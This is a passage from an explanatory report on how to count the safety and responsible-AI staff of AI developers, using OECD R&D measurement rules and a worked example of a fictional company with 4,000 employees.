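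Neither company dataset goes beyond March 2025, so they can't confirm a staff figure from 2026. They are more useful as templates for a new search, which would need to cover the same months as the staff figure and, ideally, report results with and without the fairness papers.

### Work that leaves no papers

Companies don't publish all their research, and what they hold back isn't a random sample. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons for withholding work. A safety method may also make a model more useful, which gives the company a reason to keep it from competitors. Details of a defence may help attackers get round it. And sometimes nobody wants to take the trouble to write a paper.

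These reasons affect some teams more than others. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish and some work on defending models against attack safer to keep private. A company with 20 interpretability researchers will probably look much better in a count of papers than one with 20 people working on defences against jailbreaks. The problem also affects non-profits. Juric and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the long-term risks of AI, had decided not to publish most of its work for security reasons.

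A company can also decide to publish less. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the number of public papers on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024, especially steeply at Google DeepMind. They mention reports that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons, and that it had taken on responsibility for the Gemini product. Someone checking a staff count against the number of papers alone could easily mistake such a drop for a cut in staff.

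The problem is worst for ethics reviewers and governance officers, whose work results in a changed product or an internal rule rather than a paper. Suppose the imaginary developer's 40 responsible-AI people include five researchers who publish. A literature search would find at most those five. The same search could find most of the alignment team, so the company would appear to care far more about catastrophic risk than its staffing suggests.

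Researchers generally have to ask responsible-AI practitioners what they do, as in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed. Five of the review's nine authors are at Microsoft Research, so a publication count would include five responsible-AI researchers at Microsoft for that paper. It would omit the practitioners who answered the studies' questions, even if some of them worked at Microsoft.

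## Dividing shared roles and reporting the result

Author lists miss most reviewers and rule-writers, but a company can ask its staff how they spend their time. National statistics offices have long had to ask universities a similar question, because a professor may teach, do research and sit on committees in the same week. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the handbook these offices use, explains how to count people who work on research and development (R&D). Its rules apply to safety staff only by analogy, but most of them transfer well.

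A count of safety staff needs six steps, in this order:

1. Decide what the count is for, then choose a date and a written definition that suit the purpose.
2. List the people who do the work by their function, whatever their team is called.
3. Label each role's hours by the harm they address.
4. Convert the hours to full-time equivalents (FTE).
5. Put any hours that nobody can divide honestly on an "unallocated" line.
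6. Publish the narrow count, the responsible-AI count and the combined total together.

The purpose of the count comes first because it settles many doubtful cases. Someone who wants to know how many people are trying to prevent a bioweapons disaster will treat a privacy engineer differently from someone who wants to know whether a company has cut its work on present harms. It's also wise to choose the definition, perhaps from one of the dated laws or codes, before anyone sees the totals. Otherwise the company will be tempted to pick whichever definition gives the most flattering number.

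### Finding out what people do

The OECD tells statisticians to classify R&D staff by the tasks they perform. Job titles, qualifications and seniority can help, but none of them should be the only basis for classification. A "researcher" who does a technician's work on a project counts as a technician on that project. By the same rule, a "trust engineer" who spends the year testing whether a model can help make a nerve agent counts as a dangerous-capability evaluator.

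Under the manual, an accountant who works only for one research team counts as R&D staff, but the general accounts department doesn't, even if it handles that team's budget. A safety count can treat support staff the same way, including a programme manager who works only for the alignment team and excluding the payroll office.

A company shouldn't just copy the R&D staff figures it already gives to the government. The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft supplement to the manual, lists people in AI ethics and compliance as possible support staff, to the extent that an R&D project needs them. An ethics reviewer who examines finished products might not qualify, though her work is central to a responsible-AI count. The draft also warns against listing every in-house programmer as R&D staff, partly because it's hard to separate new development from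 routine maintenance. A company that believes safety is everybody's job could similarly overcount its safety staff by including every engineer who has adjusted a content filter.

Job titles are also a poor guide to how much time people spend on research. In a survey of academic staff at Norwegian universities and colleges, Statistics Norway (2025) found that research fellows spent 68% of their working time on R&D, while professors spent 29%, plus another 8% applying for research money. An alignment researcher who now runs a large team may likewise spend less than half their time on research.

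For surveys of this kind, the OECD prefers to ask individual researchers rather than the university administration, and to cover different parts of the year, such as a week in term and a week outside it. An AI developer could ask about an ordinary week and a week just before a major release. The OECD's manual allows gaps of up to five years between surveys, which would be far too long for a red team whose work changes with every model.

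People also misremember how long they worked. A document from BELSPO, Belgium's federal science policy office, warns that when labour surveys ask people to estimate their working hours, their memories have faded and their estimates tend to be too high. The warning concerns total hours, but someone who can't remember her total probably can't say exactly how much of it went to fairness either. Project records or a two-week time diary are better evidence than a manager's guess at the end of the year.

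It's safest to collect percentages of each person's time rather than hours. Norwegian professors typically report working 46 or 47 hours a week, against a standard week of 37.5. If a professor spends 23.5 of 47 hours on research, dividing by 37.5 gives 0.63 FTE for research and another 0.63 for her other work. The OECD doesn't allow one person to count as more than one FTE in a year, so a red-teamer who works sixty-hour weeks before a launch is still one FTE.

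### The formula

Once the roles and percentages are ready, the calculation is short:

FTE in a category = sum over all roles of (people × time share × category share)

"People" is the number of people in the role. "Time share" is the fraction of a full-time job that each person gives to responsible AI and catastrophic-risk safety combined. "Category share" is the fraction of that time that belongs in the category. For each role, the category shares, including any unallocated share, must add up to 100%.

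The time share has to account for part-time contracts and for people who arrive or leave during the year. In one of the OECD's examples, an employee works 40% of full-time hours, spends 60% of that time on R&D and is employed for six months of the year. This employee counts as 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12 FTE.

### A developer with 4,000 staff

Suppose an AI developer has 4,000 employees, and its safety and responsible-AI staff on 31 December include a red team and "champions". The red team spends 40% of its time on catastrophic risks and 60% on other harms. The champions are product staff who spend half a day a week on responsible AI, much like some of the part-time staff in Microsoft's totals.

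| Role | People | Time share | Catastrophic-risk FTE | Responsible-AI FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 40 | 100% | 40 | 0 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluators | 30 | 100% | 30 | 0 |
| Fairness researchers | 25 | 100% | 0 | 25 |
| Ethics reviewers | 15 | 100% | 0 | 15 |
| Governance officers | 30 | 100% | 0 | 30 |
| Red team | 20 | 100% | 8 | 12 |
| Champions | 120 | 10% | 0 | 12 |
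| Total | 280 | | 78 | 94 |

The narrow count is 78 FTE, or 1.95% of the workforce, and the responsible-AI count is 94 FTE, or 2.35%. Together they make 172 FTE, or 4.3%. By headcount, 280 people, or 7.0%, have some duty in at least one of the two areas. A press officer could truthfully cite any of these percentages in a statement about "safety", although the largest is more than three times the smallest.

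These percentages divide FTE by headcount, as the OECD's own ratio for R&D staff does. If many of the 4,000 people work part time, the percentages are slightly too low.

The FTE counts for the two areas add up to the combined total, but the headcounts don't. Ninety people have some duty in catastrophic-risk safety and 210 have some duty in responsible AI. These figures sum to 300 because both include the 20 red-teamers. The correct headcount is 280, which counts each red-teamer once.

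The time shares of 100% are a fairly generous simplification. If the alignment researchers and evaluators spent a fifth of their time helping product teams with unrelated work, the narrow count would fall from 78 to 64. Time spent managing the safety work shouldn't be subtracted, since the OECD counts the administration of research as part of research.

The headcount is sensitive to small changes in the champions' time. The OECD recommends leaving out people whose R&D work comes to less than 0.1 FTE, or about 20 working days a year, because many tiny contributions can greatly exaggerate the total. The champions give 10% of their time, which is exactly at that threshold. If next year's diaries show 9%, all 120 drop out. The headcount then falls from 280 to 160, while the combined total falls only from 172 FTE to 160.

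### The second year

A year later, the developer has cut its fairness researchers from 25 to 10 and its ethics reviewers from 15 to 5. It has also recruited 80 more champions, for a total of 200. Everything else, including its total of 4,000 employees, is unchanged.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 280 (7.0%) | 335 (8.4%) | +55 |
| Narrow count, FTE | 78 (1.95%) | 78 (1.95%) | 0 |
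| Responsible-AI count, FTE | 94 (2.35%) | 77 (1.9%) | −17 |
| Combined total, FTE | 172 (4.3%) | 155 (3.9%) | −17 |

The developer's safety headcount has grown by a fifth, but its responsible-AI work, measured in FTE, has shrunk by nearly a fifth. The company lost 25 full-time specialists, and the 80 new champions replaced only 8 FTE of their work. It would have needed 250 new champions to keep its responsible-AI FTE level.

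Even that would have overstated the company's resources, because FTE counts every hour equally. Ten product managers who each spend half a day a week on fairness add up to one FTE, but they probably can't do what an experienced fairness researcher does in a week. A table that lists the roles separately would show readers that the company had exchanged researchers for part-time product managers.

In a year of cuts, the result depends on whether a company counts staff on one date or over the whole year. The example uses 31 December for both years. The OECD prefers a fixed date for headcounts but usually calculates FTE over a whole year. If the 15 fairness researchers had left at the end of June, a whole-year figure would show 17.5 FTE of fairness research, and half of the cut wouldn't appear until the following year. A company can use either method as long as it states which.

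### How much the red-team split matters

The 40/60 split is the softest number in the first table, so it's worth checking what happens when it changes:

| Red team's time on catastrophic risk | Narrow count | Responsible-AI count | Combined total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 102 | 172 |
| 20% | 74 | 98 | 172 |
| 40% | 78 | 94 | 172 |
| 60% | 82 | 90 | 172 |
| 80% | 86 | 86 | 172 |
| 100% | 90 | 82 | 172 |

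Each ten-percentage-point change in the split moves 2 FTE from one count to the other without changing the combined total. The choice of split matters little for most purposes, because even the most extreme assumptions keep the narrow count between 1.75% and 2.25% of the workforce. A reader who only wants to know whether that count is nearer 2% or 10% can ignore the split.

The share chosen for a shared role matters more for comparisons. A company that raised the share of its red team counted as catastrophic-risk safety from 40% to 80% would report 10% growth in that category without changing anyone's work. Two companies with identical staff could differ by as much if they chose different shares.

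The split should be based on hours, because counting tests can give a very different answer. Suppose the red team runs 80 tests for slurs and harassment, which take 10 hours each, and 20 tests for weapons advice, which take 100 hours each because specialists have to check the answers. Weapons advice then makes up 20% of the tests but 71% of the hours.

A planned split of staff time isn't good enough either. The OECD describes a government that gives universities 100 units of money and intends 30 for research, but the universities may spend 40 on research one year and 20 the next. A red team that plans to spend 40% of its time on catastrophic risk can depart from its plan in the same way, especially if a scandal over racist output takes up the team's time in the spring.

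If the team has kept no records, the developer should put all 20 people on the unallocated line. It would then report 70 FTE on catastrophic risk, 82 on responsible AI and 20 unallocated, so readers could see that the true narrow count is between 70 and 90. The combined total would still be 172. The unallocated line should include only hours that clearly went to one of these two kinds of work, even though the split between them is unknown. Research on model welfare is neither, so it stays out of all the counts.

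### An ethics board that can block a frontier release

Suppose the developer also has an ethics board of eight senior employees who each spend about ten working days a year on it, or 5% of their time. The board can stop the release of any model, including one that might help someone build a weapon.

There is a serious case for including the board in the narrow count, because a board that can refuse a release may do more to prevent a catastrophe than a team of evaluators whose warnings nobody has to act on. But most of what the board reviews may be ordinary, such as a bank's chatbot. Its members may also know little about weapons and rely on the evaluators, who are already in the count.

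The company should divide the board's hours by case. The eight members together amount to 0.4 FTE. If they spend a quarter of their time on dangerous capabilities, the board adds 0.1 FTE to the narrow count, or nothing under the OECD's threshold. These figures are small for such a powerful body because FTE measures labour, and a veto takes very little. The company should therefore describe the board's powers in a sentence beside the table.

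The board's veto is not a good reason to move all 15 ethics reviewers into the narrow count. That would raise the count from 78 to 93, even though the reviewers would still spend most of their hours on products unrelated to weapons or loss of control.

### Explainability research

Research into why a model gives a particular answer is harder to classify, because it often serves both safety and fairness work. Silva and Oduro classified papers mainly by topic. Applied to staff, their rule would count anyone who studies a model's internals as safety staff, even someone who only wants to know why the model rejects women.

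The OECD faced a version of this problem with government research budgets. In its example, the defence ministry funds a project to develop fuel cells so that soldiers have power in remote places. The content is energy research, but the main purpose is defence. The OECD's manual recommends classifying such budgets by their main purpose. This seems right for staff hours too, since readers of a safety count want to know which harms people are working to prevent.

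The objection to classifying work by purpose is that people can misrepresent the purpose. If "catastrophic risk" attracts money, researchers will relabel their existing work to fit. Whoever does the count can partly guard against this by asking who requested the project and what decision the result will inform. A tool that the lending team ordered to help write letters to applicants is responsible-AI work, even if its maker hopes it will one day catch a scheming model.

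Suppose five of the developer's 40 alignment researchers work on explainability. One writes explanations for loan applicants, two look for signs that a model is hiding its aims, and two maintain a general tool that the fairness and alignment teams both use. The researcher who writes explanations belongs in the responsible-AI count, and the two who look for hidden aims belong in the narrow count. The two who maintain the tool do work that falls under both counts, so they should go on the unallocated line unless the tool's usage records show a clear split. The developer would then report 75 FTE on catastrophic risk, 95 on responsible AI and 2 unallocated.

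Classifying work by purpose works well for a single project but badly for a whole team. The red team spends most of its hours preventing harms other than catastrophe, so classifying it as a unit would put all 20 people in the responsible-AI count and leave out the 8 FTE of work they do on catastrophic risk.

### A governance officer who writes both sets of rules

The first table puts all 30 governance officers under responsible AI. This is defensible because responsible-AI work includes internal AI governance by definition, and an officer's skills and department stay the same whether she is working on a rule about bias or one about weapons. Keeping her in one category also means the company doesn't have to debate each year what percentage of her time belongs in each.

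An officer who spends a day deciding which bioweapons test results should stop a release is working that day to prevent a catastrophe. If the red team's hours are classified by the harm they address, hers should be too. Otherwise, a company's narrow count would leave out the work of writing its frontier safety framework, even if the framework was excellent.

The second argument is stronger, and the choice can change which count is larger. If the 30 officers spend an average of 30% of their time on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, 9 FTE move from the responsible-AI count to the narrow count. The narrow count becomes 87 and the responsible-AI count 85, so the company appears to put slightly more work into catastrophic risk than into responsible AI, the reverse of the first table. Someone who can check only one split at this developer should check the governance officers' rather than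 the red team's, because there are more officers.

Some of the officers' rules can't be assigned to a single category. For example, a requirement to record every test before release applies to both bias tests and weapons tests. The company can report a day spent drafting such a rule as unallocated, or divide it in the same proportion as the officer's other work. The second method is tidier, but it makes the count look more precise than it is.

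### What to publish

The developer's public statement for the first year could be as short as this:

> On 31 December, 78 FTE worked on catastrophic-risk safety and 94 FTE on responsible AI, or 172 FTE in total, among 4,000 employees. No hours were unallocated. The work involved 280 people, 120 of them for half a day a week. We used project records to divide the red team's time 40/60 between catastrophic and other harms.

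The last sentence follows the OECD, which encourages statisticians to publish the percentages they used to divide people's time and the method behind them. A reader who thinks 40% is too high can then substitute another figure. The table of roles should go underneath, so that readers can see how the governance officers were counted.

A developer should list any unallocated hours on their own line and include them in the combined total. The OECD has a similar category for research money with no specific purpose, and its manual recommends breaking that category down by field of research so that it doesn't become a "large, uninformative item". A developer could break down its unallocated hours by role, reporting "20 FTE, all red team" instead of just "20".

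Contractors also belong on a separate line. Ten outside testers who work full time for three months contribute 2.5 FTE, which readers may want to know. But the testers aren't among the 4,000 employees, so they shouldn't be in the percentages.

### A checklist for someone else's count

Besides checking the date, definition and denominator, ask:

- Is the figure headcount or FTE? If the counter doesn't say, assume headcount.
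- Do the narrow count, the responsible-AI count and any unallocated hours add up to the combined total?
- Is any FTE figure larger than the headcount for the same people? If so, look for an error or for a team that closed partway through the year.
- Did the time shares come from records, diaries or a manager's memory?
- How many people are in the headcount for less than a tenth of their time?
- Does the conclusion survive if you move the red team's and governance officers' splits by 20 percentage points in either direction?
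- Are contractors out of both the numerator and the denominator?
- Did the counter divide shared roles in the same way last year? If not, ignore the trend until someone has recalculated the earlier figure.
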